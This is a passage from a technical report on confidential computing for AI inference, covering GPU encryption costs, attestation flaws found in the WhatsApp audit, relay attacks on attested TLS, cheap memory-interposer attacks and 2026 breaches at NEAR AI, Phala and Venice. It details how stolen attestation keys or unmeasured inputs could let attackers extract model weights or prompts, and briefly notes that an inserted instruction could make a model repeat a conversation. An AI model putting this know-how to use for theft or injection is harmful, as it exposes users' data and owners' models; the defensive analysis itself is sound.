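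Losing the weights directly would take a much larger failure, such as an unencrypted connection to the accelerator or an attacker who controls the loader. To protect the weights, reviewers should therefore check which routes can carry large amounts of data out, but protecting the keys requires checking every small structure that leaves the virtual machine.

### Links between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, which adds boundary crossings. Each GPU keeps its share of the weights during inference, so the regular traffic between GPUs consists of intermediate results. Those results can still reveal something about the customer's prompts.

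NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at first allowed a confidential virtual machine only one GPU. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer a whole group of connected GPUs. Gu and colleagues report that this mode encrypts traffic between the processor and GPU but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, because encryption would have slowed NVLink down. The protection therefore depends on no one else having access to the NVLink connections.

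NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says this works across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. Yin and Wang tested it on a server with eight B300s, which an operator can divide among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Two GPUs in the same virtual machine exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second.

Yin and Wang also found that the host still runs the software that controls the switches between the GPUs, and that the customer's attestation does not cover this software, its settings or the routes it has programmed. If a switch sent traffic to the wrong place, encryption should keep the contents secret, but the customer could not verify in advance that the routes were correct.

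Connections between servers are more awkward. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the usual direct path between a GPU's memory and a network card. Data has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the second GPU. Software handles the data at each processor along the way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave links between accelerators out of their design, so it is an incomplete guide for models that need many GPUs.

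### What the protection costs

Encryption now adds very little overhead if the software suits it, but unsuitable software can still make the overhead large. The measurements in the table come from NVIDIA, from Yin and Wang at the company Phala, and from *Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford project by Biderman, Narayan and Ré that built a private chat service. They add to Asad and Grunseid's inference figures for the B200, which also depended heavily on the software.

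| Source | GPU | Model or software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters, on the serving program SGLang with NVIDIA's changes | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models, on the serving program vLLM | 13–27% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | Model with 3 billion parameters | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | Model with 32 billion parameters | 0.3% |

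Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from moving data and commands. One connection between a program and the GPU could send data at 55 gigabytes per second with confidential mode off, but only 11 with it on.

Commands are often the larger cost during inference. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds to send the GPU one piece of work normally and 15.7 with confidential mode on. The difference of about 12 microseconds gives a simple formula:

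added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In their test, vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step. Output fell from 1,772 tokens (short pieces of text) per second to 1,179. Combining many commands into one removes most of the delay. The delay per step is fixed, so it matters less for a larger model that spends longer on each calculation. This explains why Biderman and colleagues' small model slowed much more than their large one.

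Some techniques for speeding up inference slow it down in confidential mode. vLLM normally saves time by copying results while it prepares the next step. Yin and Wang found that this shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds with confidential mode off but lengthened it by about 4 with it on, because the protected copies could not overlap with other work. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed. Most of their results come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact percentages.

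Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up in software. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by 10–18%. They lessened the effect by spreading a model over fewer GPUs. Encryption reduced the model's throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and four GPUs still produced 94% as much text as eight.

Weight loading improved the most. With the standard loader, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They wrote a loader that used several connections at once and took 8.4 seconds. The faster loader is better for users, but a model owner would have to do another audit because the new code handles the plaintext weights.

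### Replacing the bounce buffer

Chip makers are working on a way to let trusted devices access private memory directly. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. The virtual machine first checks an attestation from the device. If the virtual machine accepts it, the hardware lets the device read and write private memory and encrypts everything on the connection, including commands.

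This would improve security as well as speed. Gu and colleagues point out that bounce buffers require developers to decide which data to encrypt, and they may miss some. If the hardware encrypts the whole connection, headers and padding get the same protection as the weights. But the customer also has to trust the device, since a faulty or malicious one could read private memory.

The change was still incomplete in 2026. According to release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, cited by Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still transfer data through bounce buffers. Linux added its first support for encrypting these connections and authenticating devices in version 6.19, in February 2026.

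Linux also has to stop using bounce buffers where they would now cause a leak. Kumar K.V (2025), in *tsm*, explains that the kernel forces ordinary devices to use shared memory but must not do this for trusted ones. In a message that Gunthorpe answered in May 2026, Saleh gave the example of a transfer that starts at an unsuitable address. Linux may then fall back on a bounce buffer, which would expose the data to the host if the device was working on private data and the buffer was shared. In June 2026, developers were still revising patches to record whether each group of bounce buffers is shared or private. *dma-mapping*, part of that discussion, states that Linux must never put a trusted device's data in shared memory.

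## What a valid attestation does not prove

Key release and encrypted GPU transfers depend on someone checking an attestation first. A successful check identifies the program, but it does not show that the program is safe, that the measurement covered everything the program later read, or that the attestation came from the machine at the other end of the connection.

An audit of WhatsApp's AI service found all three gaps shortly before launch. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, runs AI models in confidential virtual machines to offer features such as message summaries without seeing the messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the service uses AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, and the user's phone checks an attestation before it sends a request. The service is designed to protect messages rather than weights, but a model owner's key service checks the same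 kind of evidence as the phone, so most of these flaws could also occur in a system that releases weights. This is an inference, since the audit did not consider theft of the model.

### The WhatsApp audit

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to do the review. Six consultants did a combined 12 weeks of work in February 2025, with full access to the source code, and treated Meta's own engineers as possible attackers. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported 28 issues in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. In April 2026, Trail of Bits drew four lessons from these issues in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

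Two of the lessons concern data that the measurement did not cover. One example was a disk image, supplied by the host, from which a virtual machine read settings when it started. A file in the image set environment variables, which are named values that Linux programs read as they start. Some of these variables can make a program load extra code, so anyone able to edit the image could run their own code inside the TEE, and the attestation would still match the approved version. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes.

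The host also supplies ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, and the measurement did not cover these either. The tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs during startup. Hess and colleagues showed that a table for a made-up device could write to a chosen address in the virtual machine's memory. An attacker could use the same kind of access to read messages or keys. Meta replaced the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, which is now part of the measurement.

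The firmware that signs AMD's attestations sometimes needs security fixes, so the WhatsApp app checked which patch level the attestation listed. But the firmware fills in that level itself, so compromised old firmware could list the newest one. AMD's certificate for the signing key is a better source. Each chip has a different signing key for each patch level, and firmware at one level can derive the keys for lower levels but not for higher ones. Old firmware therefore can't produce a signature that matches a newer certificate. The app now checks the attestation against the certificate and enforces a minimum level.

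The last lesson is that a valid attestation is not necessarily fresh. The attestation did not include a random challenge from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could copy its attestation and matching private key, then use them to impersonate the service from an ordinary computer from then on. This makes a physical attack much more practical, even if it is slow and unreliable, because the attacker only has to succeed once, on a machine bought for the purpose, and doesn't need access to a guarded data centre. Each attestation now includes a random number that the phone generates for that connection.

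Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight open, all of them low-severity or informational. It fully fixed six of the eight high-severity issues and partly fixed the other two. Those two are that outsiders still cannot reproduce the virtual machine images and that the phone could not tell whether an AMD chip belonged to Meta. Trail of Bits therefore slightly overstates the fixes when it writes that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model.

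### Other findings that matter for weights

Several findings outside the four lessons would matter more to a model owner than they did to WhatsApp. One high-severity issue was that the virtual machines running the models did not check the GPU's attestation. The phone could verify the main processor but not the GPU, which would do most of the computation. In a system that protects weights, the loader could have sent them to a GPU with its protection turned off. Meta's virtual machines now check the GPUs, and the switches between them, before the main service starts.

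An attacker can also hide code in the weights file. Meta stored its models as pickle files, a common Python format that can include code that runs when the model is loaded. Meta had recorded the hashes of its weights in a public log, but only reviewers who had signed a confidentiality agreement could see the files themselves, and malicious code is harder to spot in a model file than in source code. Meta has since moved to vLLM, which does not load pickle files.

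Meta's hash of a set of weights or prompts covers the contents of the files but not their names, a gap Meta has not fixed. Hess and colleagues give the example of two instruction files, one for summarising long conversations and one for short ones. Someone could rename the files so that the service used the instructions for short conversations on long ones, and the hash would not change. Meta replied that these files cannot run unmeasured code. That is a reasonable defence against a takeover, but it doesn't ensure that the service uses each file for its intended purpose.

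The problem with reproducible builds is harder to fix. The auditors describe an engineer who alters the bootloader to compare only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered bootloader would behave normally in every test, and Meta would publish its measurement as an approved version. The engineer could then search for a malicious file whose hash matched those four bytes, which would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, and an ordinary computer could easily do that. Meta now builds its images automatically from recorded sources, which would make the change much harder for one engineer to hide from colleagues, but outsiders still have to trust Meta's account of that process.

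One of Meta's fixes would also help with old loader versions that can still obtain a key. Approval for a virtual machine image now expires after three weeks, so a flawed version loses its approval even if nobody withdraws it. Meta also uses a clock that the hypervisor cannot influence, because a host that could set the time back could make an expired approval valid again.

In the audit, the consultants did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware. They checked each fix individually but did not review the whole system again.

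### Unmeasured inputs and padding leaks

Unmeasured inputs are roughly the reverse of padding leaks. In a padding leak, the TEE sends out a structure without setting every byte, whereas in the WhatsApp cases it took in files and tables without checking all their contents. The hardware worked correctly in both cases and would have signed an accurate measurement. The mistake was an assumption about data crossing the boundary, which the measurement does not describe.

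Unmeasured inputs seem to endanger the weights more than padding leaks do, although no published study has compared the two. A padding leak exposes a few bytes that the attacker cannot choose. If the TEE runs an unmeasured input as code, the attacker can decide what the TEE does next, including sending out the weights. In a key release system, the key service will already have released the key, because the measurement matched.

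Unsafe inputs from the host are easier to look for than leaks in outgoing data. A reviewer can list every file, table and device that the host supplies and apply Trail of Bits' rule that each must either be part of the measurement or count as potentially hostile. Removing unnecessary inputs also helps. Hess and colleagues found that Meta's kernel included a driver for a type of hardware switch that the virtual machine did not appear to need, which a malicious host could have used to reach more of the kernel's code. The equivalent rule for outgoing data would be to send only bytes that the program has set, but unset bytes don't appear on any list of files or devices.

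None of the 28 findings is a padding leak. This is weak evidence that the service had none, because the auditors' automated tests of the host interface used fuzzing, which tends to miss leaks that don't cause a crash.

### Genuine attestations from the wrong machine

TLS normally checks a server's identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation, so the client also knows what software the server is running. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and several co-authors have found two ways to mislead the client without forging anything.

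A valid attestation does not prove that the client has reached the right machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found that attested TLS protocols had replaced the check of the server's identity with attestation instead of using both. The client learns which program is running but not whose machine it is running on. In a diversion attack, an attacker on the network can redirect the connection to any TEE, anywhere, that runs the same program, so one compromised TEE could endanger every client.

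WhatsApp also had this weakness. The app accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned it. Signing keys taken from compromised AMD chips were freely available online at the time, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. Meta now records each chip when it joins the service and publishes a hash of the chip's certificate in a log run by Cloudflare. This makes an unexpected chip easier to notice but does not prove that nobody tampered with a chip before it joined.

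In a relay attack, the attacker poses as the server and passes on a real TEE's attestation as its own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for such attacks with ProVerif, a tool that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. They studied designs that send the attestation during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. A secure design has to satisfy this condition:

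if the client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with key *x*, and the TEE issued *e* on a connection with key *y*, then *x* = *y*

If the keys can differ, the client may be sharing its key with someone other than the TEE. TLS creates several keys in turn, and the researchers tested whether they can differ at three levels: the secret the two sides first agree on, the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the key that protects the application's data. The last one matters most because it encrypts the data the client sends.

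Designers try to satisfy the condition by putting something from the connection into the attestation before the hardware signs it. The researchers tested seven ways of doing this, and none prevented relaying. Four use a single item: the client's TLS random number, a separate random number for the attestation, a value calculated from the client's opening message, or the server's public key. The other three combine these items.

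The server sends its attestation partway through the handshake, before the key for application data exists, so the attestation cannot refer to that key.

Some of the methods are much easier to defeat than others. If the attestation includes only the client's random number, the attacker can forward the number to a real TEE and pass back the reply, without stealing any secret. Meta's fix for freshness used this number, which stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation but not from requesting a new one. If the attestation also includes the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. That key could leak through a bug in the TEE's code, or another party that created the key outside the TEE and installed it later might still have a copy.

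Small boundary leaks could therefore help with a relay attack. A private key is often only 32 bytes long, and a padding leak could expose part of one as easily as part of the key that decrypts the weights. However, the attacker would have to collect enough of the key while it was still useful, and leaking a few bytes at a time would probably be too slow against systems that create a new key for every connection. This is an inference, since Sardar and his co-authors did not test padding.

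Key release is less exposed to relaying, because an attacker who only forwards messages cannot decrypt the key service's reply. Diversion is a greater concern, because unless the owner limits which machines may obtain the key, anyone who can run the approved loader on genuine hardware can have the weights decrypted on a machine they physically control.

### How vendors responded

CVE-2026-33697 is the public record of the relay flaw in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing platform. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel hardware. The platform's developers accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina stress that an attacker would first have to extract a private key from the TEE, but they concede that their protocol's security depended entirely on nobody doing so. They planned to adopt a fix the researchers proposed,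 which ties the attestation to the handshake key, and then to look into sending the attestation after the handshake.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines suggesting that confidential computing is broken. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the objection is fair, because the researchers assumed the hardware was sound and found the fault in the protocol. Anjuna's alternative checks each TEE first, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and builds the connection from that secret. This is key release, so it has the same weak points. Whoever hands out the secret must still be sure that it reaches the TEE that produced the attestation, and an attacker who forged an attestation would obtain it.

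In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (September 2026) urged developers to perform attestation after the handshake, when all the keys exist. By then the vendor Privasys had made this change in two of its libraries, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's example implementation had been withdrawn from active use. According to the draft, Meta's system and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, remained vulnerable. It describes Meta's updated design as combining a random number with the server's public key, so a relay attacker would now need the private key. Meta revised its white paper again in October, so this assessment may be out of date.

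The same draft lists 14 published vulnerability records, but there are fewer separate flaws. Three records describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and five cover one kind of mistake in different pieces of Privasys software. Some of the others are simpler checking errors. For example, Cocos AI's software could accept an AMD attestation even if the field meant to tie it to the connection was empty or missing. A model owner who writes a key service could easily make a mistake like this.

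Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's system, did not find the relay attack. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit did not use formal methods such as ProVerif. They also list Meta's design as lacking freshness, while Trail of Bits considers that issue resolved. Trail of Bits seems right about old attestations, because the phone chooses a new number each time. Trail of Bits now recommends attesting to a value derived from the handshake's messages, as in a proposed standard that sends the attestation after the handshake.

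Other researchers are trying to link attestation to identity and connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* presents TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to the current connection, keeps the usual identity check and requires no changes to existing applications. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, so that a client can reject a genuine TEE that belongs to someone else. The paper argues that diverting a client to another machine is a threat only if someone can physically attack that machine.

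### Physical attacks since 2025

Physical attacks on TEEs became much cheaper in 2025. Server processors usually encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This lets them protect large amounts of memory quickly, but someone monitoring the memory traffic can see when a value repeats, and can sometimes replace current ciphertext with an older copy. Three attacks published that autumn exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

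| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to SGX enclave memory in plaintext, and a way round SEV-SNP's attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in current servers | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys that cover SGX and TDX, and secret keys from SEV-SNP virtual machines |

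All three attacks require someone to open the server, fit the board and control the host's software. A remote hacker could not do this alone, but a data centre employee might, and so might a customer with the model on its own premises.

Updates give limited protection. After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a startup check for memory modules that misreport their size, and Hess and colleagues advised WhatsApp to confirm that this check had run. Battering RAM's board behaves normally during startup and starts redirecting memory only afterwards, so it passes the check. Hess and colleagues also warn that attacks on AMD's Milan generation of server chips can extract signing keys for future patch levels. Requiring the latest firmware would not restore trust in a chip already attacked this way.

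Intel and AMD exclude these physical attacks from their threat models. To stop them, the processor would have to not only encrypt memory but also detect altered or outdated data anywhere in it. Early versions of SGX did this, but only for a small area, and extending it to hundreds of gigabytes would reduce speed and use more memory. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the people inside the provider's data center, but not for a model owner who is trying to keep weights from them.

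Official severity scores are a bad guide to this risk. Sardar and colleagues note that WireTap and TEE.fail have no CVE records, and that other hardware attacks have low scores while their own finding has a 7.5 out of 10. They conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But a harmful attack may lack a record simply because the vendor considers it out of scope.

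GPUs also have physical weak points, because the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink connections. Meta relies on the chip's packaging and the memory's speed to make the memory hard to tap, and is somewhat reassured by the lack of commercial equipment for tapping NVLink. That lack is not very reassuring in the long term, since the interposer researchers built their own equipment cheaply.

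An operator can do much to protect its own machines. Hess and colleagues recommend locked enclosures with numbered tamper-evident seals, and a certificate for each approved machine. Each machine would hold its certificate's private key only in memory, so opening the enclosure would cut the power and erase the key. They also suggest that connection certificates expire after about an hour. These measures suit Meta, which runs its own data centres. A model owner whose weights are on a customer's premises would need to install and seal the machines itself, or have someone other than the customer do so.

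### Why a stolen attestation key defeats key release

An attacker who has a chip's attestation key can sign any statement as if it came from that chip. To steal a model, the attacker signs an attestation containing the approved loader's measurement, the key service's latest challenge and the attacker's own public key. Because the signature is valid and the challenge is fresh, the key service encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key. The attacker can then recover the data key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

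The attacker never has to run the approved loader, so the loader's audit, reproducible build and freedom from padding leaks do not stop the attack. Neither do rules that the loader would enforce later, such as wiping the key when permission expires. The attacker does need a copy of the encrypted weights, but a customer who hosts the model already has one.

The key service can't tell from an attestation whether the signing key has been stolen. As Pogorelec notes about the Weight Custody Manifest, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Vendors can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. Also requiring a GPU attestation may not help much, because TEE.fail shows that an attacker with stolen processor keys can get round NVIDIA's protection too.

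The owner can limit the damage by releasing decryption keys only to specific, listed chips. Signing keys stolen from other machines, including keys already posted online, would then be useless. Hess and colleagues advise against AMD's option of a signing key that a cloud provider shares among its machines, since breaking one chip could expose the key for all of them. The list does not stop a customer from attacking an approved chip in the customer's own building, so the owner would also need physical protection there.

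## Breaches of attested inference services in 2026

Some AI companies sell private inference, in which the model runs inside a TEE so that even the operator cannot read customers' prompts. In 2026, attackers broke into two of these companies, NEAR AI once and Phala twice. A researcher also found that a third, Venice, could read answers that its encryption was supposed to hide from it. None of this required breaking the TEE hardware.

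| Case | What failed | Where the fault was | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, November | The serving software ran an attacker's code | Inside the TEE | Requests on one server, and data from other systems |
| Phala, June | The cloud interface did not check who owned a machine | Outside the TEE | Secrets and keys on about 100 customer machines |
| Phala, November | A server ran in a developer bypass mode, and an attacker got into a monitoring dashboard | The server's settings, and outside the TEE | Prompts |
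| Venice, November | The key for encrypting answers travelled outside the encrypted message | The message format | Answers (a reported weakness, not a known theft) |

These services mostly run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Venice's developer guide, *TEE & E2EE Models*, uses Qwen and GLM models in its examples. The cases therefore show how well the services protected prompts, answers and keys, and any conclusion about secret weights has to be inferred.

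### NEAR AI: an intruder inside the TEE

When NEAR AI began supplying Venice, it promised models where "nobody, including the infrastructure provider, can see the data at all". In November an attacker bypassed this protection by taking control of SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside the TEE.

Miller traces the break-in to two faults. SGLang has a control route, an address on the server through which an administrator can update a model's weights. Administrators are supposed to protect the route with a password because it turns the data it receives back into running code, but NEAR AI had not set one. That left only NEAR AI's proxy, a program that handles requests before they reach SGLang, to keep outsiders away from the route. The proxy had a bug, and between 6 and 8 November the attacker got a request through it and ran malicious code.

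NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a vulnerability in SGLang and does not mention the missing password or the proxy. Miller's explanation is more convincing because it is based on NEAR AI's own published configuration files. A service does not need to accept new weights to answer prompts, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's rule that a loader should do only what inference strictly needs would have excluded the route.

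From the inference server, the intruder moved into the rest of the company's systems. NEAR AI confirmed these losses:

- The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users from a system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already retired. The details were names and email addresses, with plan and balance information for some accounts.
- The intruder took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not run in a TEE.
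- Two customers' API keys, which give access to their accounts on the service, were in logs that the intruder could read.

NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. But it says the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode. The company writes that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". Miller dates the attack to some time between 6 and 8 November, so the exposure may have lasted longer than the one day NEAR AI acknowledges.

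Neither NEAR AI nor Miller says that the intruder could reach model weights, and they had no reason to, since the models were open. If the weights had been secret, the intruder could probably still have reached them, and would not have needed the decryption key, because SGLang loads the weights and controls the GPU that holds them. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 100 gigabytes in about 13 minutes, so an attacker with a few hours inside could copy a large model unless something limited how much data the TEE could send. Copying the same model through a padding leak would take billions of structures.

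NEAR AI replaced its credentials, fixed SGLang on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. It says it will examine the inference software and the services around the enclave as rigorously as the enclave.

Two days after the attack, NEAR AI had not named the affected versions of SGLang or said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). The browser company Brave runs some chats with its Leo assistant on NEAR AI's TEEs, using the model GLM 5.3 Flash, and NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any of them. The configuration file that Miller cites for the missing password is for the same model, but this does not establish that the intruder saw Leo's chats.

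### Phala in June: changing other people's machines

Phala rents out confidential virtual machines, on which customers run their own software. In June, an attacker stole secrets from about 100 of these machines through the web API that customers use to manage them, which runs outside the TEE.

According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), several interface functions for changing a machine accepted its ID without checking that the sender of the request belonged to the workspace that owned it. One of these functions changed the pre-launch script, which runs with full privileges inside the virtual machine after the machine has decrypted the customer's secrets and just before the customer's programs start. The attacker replaced the script with one that sent those secrets to an outside server. Saving the change also restarted the machine, so the new script ran immediately.

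The stolen data could include passwords, keys that Phala's key service had derived for the application, and credentials for downloading the customer's software. The attacker also tried to take connection keys and cryptocurrency wallets, but those are normally stored in the customer's containers, which had not started yet.

Phala says the attack did not affect its TEE hardware or attestation. That is probably right, but customers' machines still gave decrypted secrets to a script the customers had never approved. Either the check before key release did not cover the script, or the key service accepted a change made through Phala's interface as if the owner had approved it. Phala does not say which. The attack worked only on machines that used Phala's "offchain" key service. The bug could not affect machines that used its blockchain-based "onchain" service, because they took a different path.

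This is close to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of an attacker who edits one policy in a cloud account to get a model's decryption key. A customer who kept such a key among the machine's secrets would have lost it in June, though the thief would still have needed a copy of the encrypted weights. Phala's account does not mention model weights, so this too is an inference.

The attacker spent about seven hours building and testing tools before making the first unauthorised change late on 31 May, and then sent only three to five requests a minute to stay below simple rate limits. The attacker may have found some of the target machines' IDs in public attestation data, which is published so that outsiders can verify a machine. An ID alone should not have let anyone change a machine. A customer noticed something odd on the afternoon of 1 June, before Phala's own monitoring did, and Phala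 fixed the bug an hour later.

Phala's developers had written the faulty function with an AI coding assistant, which used a simpler machine lookup that omitted the ownership check. The function worked in normal tests because testers were changing machines they owned. The fix took about one line per affected function.

Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), published the same day, told affected customers to replace their machines and secrets. Undoing the changes stopped further theft but could not recover what the attacker already had. Phala has since added a test that stops a build if any function acts on a machine without checking its owner. It also plans to offer an extra confirmation step before someone changes a script, and to limit where a machine can send data. This limit would be especially useful for secret weights, because it could stop a malicious program from sending out a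 large file, but Phala describes it as longer-term work.

### Phala in November: a TEE in bypass mode

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos placed canary tokens, which are unique fake passwords, keys and links, in two million AI prompts. Each token appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt or a copy of it. Using this method, Dragos found breaches at three providers.

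None of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped knew about the theft until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the thief also obtained requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. Copies made there would be useless if the customer's software had already encrypted the prompts for a TEE. The article does not identify which provider had the largest breach.

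OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many AI providers, dropped three of them after its own investigation. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three but links to an incident report from Phala. According to Miller, they are apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, and Phala runs only TEE-based inference.

According to Miller, Phala's server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker broke into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. Miller cites Phala's incident report for the dashboard breach and concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which customers' traffic passed through Phala software in bypass mode.

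There had been another warning in August. Juraj (2026), who develops a program that encrypts prompts for Venice, examined their route through Phala's machines. A gateway in one TEE decrypts the prompt and requests an attestation from a GPU server before passing the prompt on. The gateway can block the prompt if the check fails, but Phala had turned this off for Venice's traffic. A failed check was recorded in a signed receipt, and the gateway sent the prompt anyway. Miller does not link this setting to the November breach, but in both cases a service had the right protection and did not enforce it.

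Secret weights might have been better protected than customer prompts in this case, because a model owner can run its own key service and have it withhold the key from any machine in bypass mode. A customer who sends a prompt through several companies usually depends on one of them to check for bypass mode. No published test compares the two situations.

OpenRouter, which had been Phala's main source of traffic, sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before 11 November and none afterwards. OpenRouter also withdrew the label "Zero Data Retention", a promise not to store prompts, from 125 endpoints (individual model services), some only as a precaution. It wants assurances and validation before restoring the label to any of them.

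The breach is weak evidence about whether TEE providers are more or less safe than others. Miller points out that they handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one TEE provider in a group of three is more than their share of traffic would predict, but three is a very small sample.

### Venice: the wrong key for the answer

In Venice's end-to-end encrypted mode, the customer's software encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The software also creates a key pair and sends the public key with the request, and the TEE uses that key to encrypt the answer.

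The weakness is in how the public key is sent. Venice tells developers to send it as a header, a labelled line attached to the request outside the encrypted messages. According to Miller, Venice's server rewrites this header on every request. An employee or intruder who controlled the server could therefore insert a different public key and read the answers. The researcher KTibow, who reported the flaw, added in late November that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the conversation. The answer would reveal the earlier prompts too, without anyone breaking their encryption.

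This is a marshalling flaw because a field that determines who can read the answer was sent outside the protected message. A padding leak has the opposite cause, since it sends out bytes that should have stayed in the enclave. The TEE carries out its instructions correctly in both cases, though here it would encrypt the answer for the wrong person.

The flaw would not directly expose weights. A well-designed key release avoids the same mistake by including the recipient's public key in the attestation. An owner who sent that key separately would recreate Venice's problem with much more at stake.

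Venice's guide acknowledges that definitions of the tools a model can use are also sent unencrypted, and that Venice receives the whole request in plaintext in a simpler mode that uses a TEE without end-to-end encryption. The sample programs accept Venice's own statement that an attestation is valid, but the guide warns developers to check Intel's evidence themselves in a real product. Its security advice does not cover someone replacing the encryption key for the answers.

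The problem extends beyond one company's code. According to Miller, NEAR AI designed the message format, and Phala has kept it as an older way to connect to its service.

### What volunteer reviewers saw and missed

Much of this software is public, and volunteers had examined it closely before the attacks. One group, Teemoon, came very close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. Teemoon makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service and has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July. In August, its reviewers noted that SGLang's control routes had no password. In September, they added that NEAR AI's proxy was the only barrier between those routes and outside requests.

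Teemoon's audits missed that one of the routes could run code and that the proxy had a bug. The company later wrote that its audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain". The open door was the route's missing password, which was worth fixing on its own because it meant that one mistake in the proxy could expose the server. The route still had no password in November.

Reviewers did less well with Venice. Two of the four reviews that missed the header flaw were by Juraj. Juraj's August summary lists six weaknesses, including the check that did not block machines that failed it. Juraj considered two of the weaknesses most serious. Someone might have installed a key for remote access to the gateway, which the attestation would not reveal, and nobody had measured the software on the GPU server. Juraj also found that the gateway ran a developer version of its operating system.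 Juraj still concluded that Venice "genuinely cannot read your prompts", which KTibow's work contradicts.

The volunteers' method may explain part of this. Miller describes it as collecting the attestation evidence and looking for places where the host could change what runs without the attestation showing it. This is a good way to find a hidden login or unmeasured software, but it is less suited to the NEAR AI and Venice flaws, where the approved software could behave exactly as published and still let an attacker in. A reviewer looking for those flaws has to check what an outsider could send to the program and which parts of each message the encryption leaves exposed.

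These services have had little professional review. Miller knows of only one paid audit of their software, which zkSecurity did in 2025. It covered dstack, which NEAR AI's and Phala's systems, and therefore Venice's encrypted mode, are built on. Miller also found no bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, for any of the private inference providers. Meta, by comparison, paid for 12 weeks of consultants' work before it launched WhatsApp's service. An owner of valuable secret weights would need at least that much review, covering the serving software and the management interface as well as the TEE.

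## How weights can be exposed through outputs and partial shielding

The 2026 break-ins depended on mistakes in software or settings, but a model's owner can also expose information about the weights through software that works as intended. Some systems give an ordinary GPU a disguised copy of the weights, and the disguise may be weaker than its designers thought. Any system that answers questions also reveals a little about the model with each answer.

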